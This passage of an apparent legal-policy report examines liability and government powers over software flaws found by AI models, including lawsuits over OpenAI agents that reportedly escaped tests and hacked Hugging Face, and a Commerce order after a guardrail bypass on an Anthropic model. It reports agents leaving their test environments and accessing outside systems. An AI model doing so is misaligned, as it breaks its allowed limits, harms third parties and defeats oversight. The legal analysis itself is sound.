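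A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges, but the difficulty in charging a developer is intent. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that, under the Justice Department's rules, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew at the time why the access was not allowed. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring a charge under the current Act.

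Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued the opposite to a Senate committee. He said the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" throughout. The comparison is effective, but the law does not treat software as an employee. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits for its benefit in the course of their work, but no court has decided whether a model's apparent purpose can substitute for a person's.

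Mondaq suggests that a prosecutor could get around the problem by using the part of the CFAA that covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". The prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to test a model's hacking skills with its safeguards switched off and some route to the internet left open. But recklessness in that clause applies to the damage, so the prosecutor would still have to prove that somebody intended the access.

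The precedents Mondaq cites have the same weakness, because both defendants meant to reach other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant to keep its models inside the test. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose program spread out of control, but he had designed it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court let car owners sue over a faulty software update that Porsche had meant to send to their cars.

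Repeated escapes could weaken that defence. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company to have one could claim ignorance. That goes too far, because knowing something might happen is different from intending it. A company would be in much more trouble if its staff watched a model break in and let it continue. California alleges something close to this about a later OpenAI test. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state's complaint describes a model that reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. The company's liability could depend heavily on what its staff knew during those two hours.

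### Investigations and lawsuits

Federal prosecutors had announced no investigation of the intrusions by late September. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested to Congress that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, but the order doesn't settle whether a developer "uses" a model that has escaped its test.

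The states have been more active. *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* (Mack, 2026) reports that fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI in August to preserve its records. On 28 September Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party. National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks* (2026) calls this a new lawsuit, but Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes it as a step in a case Florida brought in June.

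A day later Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI in California under a state law against knowingly accessing a computer, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. LASST also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted "knowingly". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

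LASST was not the victim of the intrusion, so it must also show that it has a right to sue. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. A 2023 California Supreme Court decision supports this argument, because it allowed a doctors' association to sue an insurer on similar grounds. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, had not acted.

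On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought the largest case so far. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance by failing to secure and monitor its tests. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. As IBTimes UK points out, that does not mean 80 attacks succeeded, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

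California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently, but the greater threat is an order that controls how OpenAI tests its models. Public nuisance is an old claim that California courts have applied to lead paint, but nobody seems to have won with it over an AI system's intrusion.

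Hugging Face's best claim would probably be negligence, which requires a lack of reasonable care but no intent to break in. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. American law is stricter than this comparison implies, because people who keep wild animals usually have to pay for injuries the animals cause, however careful the owners were. A court might hesitate to treat AI tests that strictly, but it could plausibly apply ordinary negligence.

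Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed changing the federal rule on intent. Their bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. The legal argument would then focus on the developer's precautions rather than its intent.

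### Keeping quiet about a flaw that attackers later use

No American court seems to have held an outside finder liable for keeping quiet about a flaw that criminals later exploited. Finders generally have no duty to report flaws, and a victim would also have trouble proving that silence caused the attack. The developer could reply that maintainers might not have fixed the flaw in time anyway. Anthropic's figures would support that defence, since most of the flaws it has reported have no known patch.

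Even vendors that kept quiet about flaws in their own products have escaped some claims. After researchers remotely took control of a Jeep in 2015, owners sued its manufacturer, arguing that they had paid too much for vulnerable cars. A federal appeals court threw out their case in 2022 because they had not supported the claim of overpayment with evidence.

Silence is riskier when it makes a company's other statements misleading. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and kept this quiet for months. Its parent company, Alphabet, later agreed to pay investors $350 million to settle a claim that it had misled them. Similarly, a developer might be liable for telling investors or customers that it promptly disclosed every serious flaw when it was withholding some. People whose computers were attacked through those flaws would still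 have no obvious claim.

A developer that stored its findings carelessly would have a weaker defence than one that merely kept quiet. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court held that an employer had to take reasonable care to protect its workers' sensitive data from hackers. The same court had found no duty to rescue the drowning man in *Yania v. Bigan*, but in *Dittman* the employer had created a risk by collecting the data. People harmed by attacks using a stolen list of flaws could make the same argument against the developer that compiled it, but this would be a new kind of case.

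### Publishing too early, or getting it wrong

Vendors and others have more often gone to court over publication. Their usual aim has been to stop a talk or a paper.

| Case | What the finder or reporter did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco and ISS v. Lynn (US, 2005) | Gave a talk about a flaw in Cisco's routers | Settled within a day; Lynn agreed not to discuss it further |
| MBTA v. Anderson (US, 2008) | Planned a talk about Boston's subway fare cards | One judge blocked it; another lifted the order ten days later |
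| NXP v. Radboud University (Netherlands, 2008) | Planned a paper on a chip used in travel cards | The court refused to block it |
| Volkswagen v. Garcia (England, 2013) | Planned a paper on the security of car keys | The court blocked it; a version with one sentence removed appeared in 2015 |
| Keeper Security v. Goodin (US, 2017) | Reported on a flaw in a password manager | Settled without a ruling on defamation |

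These cases mostly involved individuals or universities, for whom even a short-lived court order could be serious. The Boston students missed their conference, even though they later won. A frontier developer can afford to fight for longer, and in the United States, constitutional protection of free speech makes it hard to ban accurate statements about a public danger.

Working exploit code has less legal protection than a description of a flaw. American courts treat code as speech but allow more regulation of what it does, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The UK goes further and makes it a crime to supply a hacking tool if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for an offence. A developer could risk prosecution under that law if it published an exploit on day 90 knowing that most users had no patch. No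 court appears to have made a finder pay for attacks that strangers carried out using information the finder had published.

A developer risks a defamation claim mainly when a finding is false, because the vendor has to show that the developer told someone else something untrue that damaged the vendor's reputation. Sending a mistaken report only to the vendor therefore isn't defamation, but sending it to other companies or the public could be. Even the findings that outside firms reviewed for Anthropic included some false alarms, so thousands of unchecked claims would be bound to include more. Courts would also consider how careful the developer had been, which is another reason to have people check serious findings before disclosing them.

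A developer that sells security tools could also be sued for false advertising if it wrongly announces that a competitor's product is dangerous. In 2023 a federal appeals court let the software company Enigma proceed with such a claim against Malwarebytes, a rival whose security program had labelled Enigma's products "malicious" and "threats".

### Should the law protect AI developers that look for flaws?

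A safe harbour protects people from liability if they meet set conditions. Those in the United States are fragile. The DMCA exemption expires unless officials renew it, the Justice Department can withdraw its charging policy, and neither stops a vendor from suing over a licence. An AI developer may search thousands of products, each with its own licence, and a single hostile vendor could delay its work by suing. If fear of lawsuits keeps developers from searching commercial software, attackers will be more likely to find its flaws first.

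Congress could also limit this protection to developers that report confirmed flaws within a fixed time, keep records for an independent auditor, and do not use or sell the flaws. American law doesn't generally require any of this now, so the public would gain new safeguards in return.

Opponents can point out that developers have found tens of thousands of suspected flaws without special protection. Developers also have lawyers and can ask vendors for permission, which many independent researchers would struggle to get. The 2026 intrusions make such protection even harder to win politically. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed a "liability exemption" for AI labs. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley argues that developers would train their models more carefully if they were held responsible for what their agents did.

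These objections are strong for tests on other people's running systems, where a mistake can shut down a hospital. They are much weaker when a developer searches its own copy of the software, because that puts nobody's machine at risk as long as the model stays inside the test environment. Congress could protect such searches and honest reporting of their results, while leaving developers fully liable if a model escaped the test environment.

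The reporting deadline would be the hardest condition to write. If it were too short, developers would send volunteer maintainers thousands of reports at once to keep their legal protection. If it allowed a delay whenever a maintainer was busy, a developer could stay protected while holding a large store of unreported flaws. One answer would be to let maintainers ask for a slower pace, but require the developer to tell an independent coordinator how many flaws it had yet to report to them and how long those had been waiting.

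## Can a government compel, seize or classify what a developer knows?

An American AI developer can usually keep a software flaw secret, but officials may want to know about it so they can get it fixed or use it against a foreign target. No single US law lets them demand a company's whole list of flaws, and none lets them classify a list that the company compiled on its own. They have to rely on older powers, most of which Congress wrote with factories and telephone companies in mind. Some of these powers could let officials obtain a stored report about a flaw. Others could let them restrict the model that produced the report, as the Commerce Department showed in June 2026.

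### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President make a company accept a government order and fill it before other customers' orders. He can do so whenever he deems it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so this condition is easy to meet.

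The Pentagon could probably use such an order to have Anthropic scan a weapons supplier's code ahead of other customers' code, since Anthropic already sells a code-scanning product. An order for the company's stored list of flaws would be harder to justify. The Act covers materials and services, and it counts technical information as a material only if the information is ancillary to using a product. Commerce's rules also let a firm reject an order for something it doesn't supply, unless the department directs otherwise, and Anthropic reports its findings to maintainers rather than selling them.

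The Act's power to demand information applies more easily to a list of flaws. Officials can require reports and inspect a company's records where this is "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Administering it includes studying whether American industry can support national defence. Officials must first define the inquiry's purpose and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Anyone who refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. A survey of unpatched flaws in defence suppliers' software would plausibly qualify. A demand for exploits to use abroad probably wouldn't, because it has little to do with American industry.

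Both Democratic and Republican administrations have tried to use the Act on technology firms. In 2011 the Commerce Department made telecoms companies list the foreign-made equipment and software in their networks. In October 2023 President Biden used the Act to require AI developers to report the results of safety tests on their most powerful models, including how well the models found vulnerabilities and wrote exploits. The order did not require lists of flaws, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pentagon officials threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, during a dispute over military use of its models.

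Most of the Act's powers are temporary. Congress let them lapse in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse* explains that agencies can't award new priority contracts during a lapse but can arguably still place priority orders under some existing contracts. The latest expiry date was 30 September 2026. A draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved it to 11 December, and the President signed the stopgap law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* that he used the Act's financing powers for oil production on 22 October.

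A House committee voted 41–0 in April for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill might not restrict the use of these orders for software flaws very much, because President Obama declared a national emergency over foreign hacking in 2015 and his successors have repeatedly renewed it.

The Act no longer lets the government seize property, because Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953. The year before, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during a labour dispute without authority from Congress. A separate law still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers articles and materials for the armed forces, and a list of software flaws does not easily fit that description.

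### Subpoenas, letters and surveillance orders

A federal grand jury, which investigates crimes in secret, can subpoena a company's documents. If criminals broke into a hospital through a flaw that Anthropic had found, prosecutors could demand Anthropic's report on it. In *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a company challenging a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant must show there is no reasonable possibility that the documents are relevant. Anthropic would almost certainly lose that argument over that report, but would have a better chance against a demand for thousands of unrelated ones.

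Prosecutors may share with intelligence officials any grand jury material that involves foreign intelligence, so a report of a software flaw obtained as evidence could reach an agency that wants to exploit the flaw. Agents can also seize files with a search warrant if they persuade a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime.

The cybersecurity agency CISA has a subpoena power specifically for vulnerabilities, but can't use it to learn about new ones. When CISA already knows that a device on the internet has a particular flaw, it can make the internet provider identify the owner so that CISA can warn them.

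The FBI can send a national security letter without a judge's approval in an investigation of terrorism or foreign spying. In the main kind sent to communications companies, the FBI asks for a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, and often forbids the company to mention the letter. Google and Cloudflare have received them. If a developer counts as a communications provider, such a letter might help the FBI identify someone who had used a model to find flaws, but it does not cover that person's conversation with the model or the developer's own research.

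Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government collect the contents of messages. Once a special court had approved its yearly plan, the government could direct communications companies to help it target foreigners abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*. Congress broadened the definition of those companies in 2024, and it would plausibly include a developer that stores customers' chats. If a foreign target used Claude to find a flaw, an agency could get the chat. The agency could not use the section to collect the results of Anthropic's own scans, because those are not a target's communications.

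Yahoo challenged an earlier version of this power and lost in 2008. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for tighter limits on surveillance, says the fine for refusing a valid directive is at least $250,000 a day. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but Michigan Public (2026) reported that companies would have to keep handing over material until the court's existing authorisation expired.

### The All Writs Act and the 2016 Apple case

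The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". An order must support an existing case or warrant, so the Act gives officials no general power to demand help. In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court used it to make a phone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI could manage without its help.

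In February 2016 a judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would let the FBI guess the passcode on the iPhone of a dead attacker from the San Bernardino mass shooting without erasing its data. Apple refused, arguing that the order would force its engineers to create a tool that endangered other customers. The FBI dropped the case on 28 March, after an outside party sold it another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court decided the question. A judge in Brooklyn had refused a similar request in a drug case a month earlier.

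A developer that had found an unpatched iPhone flaw would have some better arguments than Apple. It didn't make or sell the phone and doesn't control its software, so its connection to the suspect is weaker. But handing over an existing exploit is less work than writing new software, and the government could argue that it had no other way into the phone. No court seems to have decided such a case.

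The FBI then told reporters that it could not submit its new method to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's disclosure review, because it had bought the use of the tool but not the technical details. A government can therefore benefit from a private firm's secret without being able to tell the vendor about the flaw.

### Export controls and patent secrecy

Export rules can restrict whom a developer tells about a flaw. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added tools for creating or delivering "intrusion software" to its control list. When the US Commerce Department proposed rules to implement this in 2015, security researchers protested that the rules might have required them to get a licence before reporting a bug to a foreign vendor. The Wassenaar countries agreed on exemptions in 2017, and the American rules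 took effect in March 2022.

Those rules require licences for some hacking systems and for some of the know-how used to develop them, with stricter limits on government buyers in countries such as China and Russia. They exempt know-how shared for "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them. These rules would therefore let Anthropic explain a flaw in detail to OpenBSD, a project based in Canada, without a licence. The exemption would not cover selling the same knowledge to a foreign spy agency.

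Commerce has also used its export powers against companies that sell hacking tools. In 2021 it put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on a list that restricts what American companies can supply to it.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which covers patent applications, has little bearing on software flaws. If a defence agency believes that publishing an application would harm national security, the patent office can order the applicant to keep the invention secret for a year at a time. An applicant who breaks the order can be imprisoned for up to two years. In recent years, more than 6,000 orders have been in force at once. In 1978 the office imposed orders on a computer scientist's encryption device and a voice scrambler, but withdrew both within months after public criticism.

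The Act applies only to inventions in patent applications, and a mistake in somebody else's code is not an invention. The Act could apply if a developer tried to patent a new method of finding flaws, but the developer could avoid that by keeping the method a trade secret.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had told the government about a way around those guardrails. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

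Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company it needs an export licence for something specific. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, could use the models. The company said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned off both models for every customer. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*.

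Commerce cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for that worry, but they have serious doubts about its legal basis for acting. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule also concerns particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner. Bloomberg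 Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the order as extending technology-transfer laws to the mere use of a model.

These objections look strong, particularly the one about remote access, since people who typed questions into Fable never received a copy of it. But they are hard to bring before a judge because the 2018 Act exempts the department's decisions from the usual statute on court review. A challenger mostly has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on the first ground. The government withdrew the order about two weeks later, apparently before any court had ruled on it.

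Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, letting selected American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic agreed to work with the government on security for future releases and to report malicious activity involving its models. Commerce reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. A private letter thus gave officials lasting influence over Anthropic's later models without a new law or a court's approval.

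The order controlled access to the models and did not require Anthropic to hand over information about any flaws. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that Anthropic's American staff had to stop using the models or that the company lost its stored findings. For two weeks, outside defenders had no access to either model, while Anthropic still had its list of flaws. A government that restricts a model to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading may leave the developer's knowledge more exclusive than before.

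### When can officials classify a flaw?

President Obama's Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets the main rules for classifying information in the United States. Officials can classify only information that is "owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the government. The information must also fall into a listed category, and an authorised official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

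One of the categories covers vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure related to national security, so a serious flaw could easily meet those last two conditions. But a flaw that Anthropic finds in public code, at its own expense and on its own computers, does not meet the first. The order defines "control" as the power of the agency that originated the information to regulate access to it. No agency originated Anthropic's report, so officials can't classify it merely because it would be useful to them.

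A government contract can make a developer's findings subject to classification. If the Pentagon pays Anthropic to look for flaws, the company is producing information for the government, and the contract normally specifies which parts to treat as classified. Access to government data can have the same effect, even without payment. If an agency lets a model read classified code, a report describing a flaw in that code would normally be classified too, because it reveals something about the code.

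If Anthropic gives a report to an agency, the agency can classify what it adds, such as a note on which foreign ministries run the software. This should not affect the copy Anthropic already has, although the company might come under pressure to treat it as secret.

Criminal law extends somewhat further than classification, because the Espionage Act of 1917 can punish people who pass on information "relating to the national defense" even if it isn't classified. Courts have generally limited the Act to information the government tries to keep secret, which protects a developer working from public code. A flaw in a fighter jet's software would be much riskier to discuss, however the developer found it.

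### What the Constitution protects

If officials can't classify a flaw, they could ask a court to stop the developer from publishing it. The First Amendment makes such orders, known as prior restraints, very hard to get. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a leaked classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a prior restraint. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

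A developer that discovered a flaw itself is in a better position than the newspapers, which were printing leaked government secrets. Its position is worse in that a working exploit for a power station's control system might shut the station down, a danger the history printed by the newspapers didn't pose. A judge could decide that publishing such an exploit before a patch existed would meet Stewart's test, while still allowing the developer to tell the vendor in private.

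*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is closer to a developer's situation. Howard Morland, a journalist, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions from public sources and interviews. The Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. A federal judge blocked Morland's article in March. The government dropped the case in September after a newspaper published similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional.

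Congress has passed no comparable law for software flaws. It could, but the *Progressive* case also shows why such a law might fail in practice. If other people with similar models can find the same flaw, an order silencing one developer keeps it secret only until someone else publishes or uses it.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that such property includes trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data on its pesticides, and the agency wanted to publish some of the data and use it when considering competitors' products. The Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted without such a promise.

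The ruling would not entitle a developer to refuse to hand over details of a flaw, because the usual remedy is compensation afterwards. The developer would also have to show that the flaw was a trade secret whose value depended on secrecy, which is an awkward argument for a company that promises to give its findings away. Brokers have offered more than $1 million for a single set of phone exploits, but a developer that never planned to sell could hardly claim that price. It might have a stronger case if officials took its search methods, which it uses to make money.

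### Britain, Australia and China

Other countries have broader laws for making companies help their police or intelligence agencies.

| | Britain | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Investigatory Powers Act 2016 | Assistance and Access Act 2018 | National Intelligence Law 2017 |
| Who can demand help | A minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Police forces and the domestic security agency, or ministers for new capabilities | Intelligence agencies |
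| What they can demand | A standing ability to help carry out warrants, including removing encryption the company applied | Technical information, use of existing tools, or new capabilities | That organisations and citizens "support, assist and cooperate" |
| Main limit | The demand must be necessary and proportionate | The company need not create a "systemic weakness" | Help must be in accordance with the law, with no independent court to enforce this |

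Britain can issue companies technical capability notices, which are meant to help carry out warrants. Companies generally may not reveal that they have received one. In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that Apple had received a notice requiring access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple then withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. The law applies to telecommunications operators, a term broad enough that it may include an AI developer with a chat service. But a demand for every flaw in other companies' products would be hard to justify as help with carrying out warrants.

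The Australian law probably comes closest to a power to demand information about a particular flaw. It applies to many companies whose software or online services have users in Australia, and a compulsory notice can require "technical information". If police were trying to open a suspect's phone, they might use a notice to ask Anthropic what it knew about flaws in that model of phone. Agencies have mostly relied on voluntary requests, so the limits of the compulsory notices are largely untested.

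The ban on systemic weaknesses might not help much here. Under the ban, the authorities cannot force a company to create a weakness that would endanger other users, or stop a company from repairing one. A flaw in an iPhone already exists, and Apple is the company that repairs it. The ban would protect Apple's right to release a patch, but it is less clear that it would protect Anthropic's freedom to warn Apple.

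China's law is the broadest of the three and sets out no detailed procedure for challenging a demand. Together with the country's two-day reporting rule for vendors, it gives a Chinese AI developer little basis for refusing an intelligence agency that asks about a particular flaw.

### The same flaw from four sources

Suppose Claude finds a flaw that lets an outsider take over a popular brand of router used by banks and the US military. Officials' options depend largely on how Anthropic learned of the flaw.

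**Anthropic found the flaw independently.** It downloaded the router's open-source software and searched it at its own expense. Officials can't classify the report, and Anthropic can tell the manufacturer immediately. Officials could ask for the report, subpoena it if criminals had used the flaw, or try to demand it under the Defense Production Act. None of these would give them a general right to stop Anthropic from getting the flaw fixed.

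**Anthropic found it under a defence contract.** The Pentagon paid for the search, so it can classify the result. Even if it doesn't, standard Pentagon contracts bar a company from releasing unclassified information about the work without approval, unless an exception applies. The Pentagon might send the flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process and decide to keep it secret, leaving the banks exposed. Courts enforce secrecy agreements strictly. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's book profits because he had published without the agency's review, even though the government did not claim the book contained classified information.

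Anthropic would be in a better position if it could prove that it found the flaw before the contract began. Its public ledger of hashes could help if the finding was on it and an outsider had saved a dated copy of the ledger.

If an Anthropic model finds a flaw in code that exists only on a secret network, the agency can classify the report, and Anthropic has no outside vendor to warn. Mythos has probably found such flaws already. A US official told AP that it had identified vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with intelligence agencies.

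The problem is harder if the military's secret system contains the same open-source code as the bank's router. The military's use of the code may be secret even though anyone could find the flaw in it. Anthropic could search the public copy again, but employees who had seen the classified report might reveal its contents by telling the company where to look. The safest course would be to ask the agency for permission to report the flaw, or to leave the new search to people who knew nothing about the first one.

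**A customer found the flaw using Claude.** Anthropic's business terms give customers the rights to what the model writes for them, so the finding belongs to the customer, and Anthropic's staff may never read it. If Anthropic has stored the conversation, American investigators would normally need a warrant to obtain its contents, but they could also go directly to the customer. If the customer was a defence contractor, its contract might make the finding classified, and Anthropic could be storing it on ordinary servers without knowing that.

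## What do governments receive from the developers by agreement?

The US government's compulsory powers are poorly suited to software flaws, so it has mostly asked AI developers to cooperate. It wants reports of the flaws their models find and early access to the models. Access to a model may be more useful to an intelligence agency than the reports, because the agency can use it to look for flaws the software's vendor doesn't know about.

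### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that chose to take part. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive American networks and also spies on foreign ones. The clearinghouse would stop organisations from duplicating each other's searches for flaws, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which to fix first.

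The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The launch statement does not mention the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, so the NSA's everyday role is unclear.

*White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House declined to name the companies involved. An official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to search for flaws. Developers may therefore help search for flaws as well as report them, but the order does not require any developer to hand over its backlog.

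Gold Eagle takes in AI-generated reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that qualifies for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE, an online platform where finders, vendors and coordinators can discuss a flaw in private. CERT/CC, the long-established coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, runs VINCE. CISA says in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* that it aims to publish at the same time as the finder and the vendor.

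Accounts differ on where a firm should send its reports. In July, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle, open to anyone who wanted to report a flaw. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that passes only selected reports to VINCE. The second account fits better with later guidance in which CISA tells people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure" (quoted in the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026).

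As of late July, the government had not explained how Gold Eagle would rank flaws. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method that uses a series of questions instead of a numerical score. The questions in CISA's version include whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, and how badly it would affect essential services. The answers lead to one of four decisions, ranging from routine monitoring to immediate action.

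The White House claimed at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. As of mid-November, the government does not appear to have published a count of reports received or flaws repaired. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the Treasury needed to record a baseline "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

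On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and CISA told organisations to repair two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, or take the affected systems offline. The flaws were the autumn's best-known AI-assisted discovery, but CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* does not connect the warning with Gold Eagle. It reports that the NSA's classified internal network went down in November. The Director of National Intelligence blamed the PHP patches, while the NSA attributed the outage to routine maintenance. If the director was right, even an urgent repair can take down an important system, so Gold Eagle would need to help owners install patches safely as well as quickly.

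### May an agency spy with a flaw reported for repair?

The executive order and the launch statement both describe a defensive programme, but neither forbids an agency from using a reported flaw to break into foreign systems before the vendor repairs it. K&L Gates noted on 29 July that the government had published no confidentiality terms for submissions. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists who would see the findings, and for how long, among the open questions. Participants may have signed stricter terms in private.

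The Vulnerabilities Equities Process doesn't restrict how the government uses flaws that vendors already know about. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) limits review to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known, and it counts a flaw as publicly known once the vendor is aware of it. If Anthropic reports a router flaw to the manufacturer and to Gold Eagle on 1 March, and the manufacturer releases a patch on 30 April, the flaw never qualifies for review. Officials can't keep it from the manufacturer, but the process also doesn't stop the NSA from using it during those 60 days, or afterwards against routers whose owners haven't installed the patch.

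A developer that told only the government, as OpenAI's disclosure policy allows, would take a bigger risk. The 2017 charter exempts flaws that come from security researchers and are "intended to be disclosed in a rapid fashion", which should cover most reports sent in for repair. The exemption removes the review, but it sets no deadline for telling the vendor and does not ban anyone from using the flaw in the meantime. If officials decided that the exemption did not apply, a board that includes the NSA, the CIA, the Treasury and Homeland Security could vote to keep the flaw secret, and would reconsider that decision once a year.

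The charter also recognises that agreements with private partners, such as non-disclosure agreements, may restrict what the government can disclose. Agencies can leave some flaws covered by such agreements out of the normal review, under conditions in a classified annex. Such an agreement could protect a company's secrets but also keep a flaw from the people who need to fix it. A developer worried about espionage would need a clause limiting how agencies could use the flaw.

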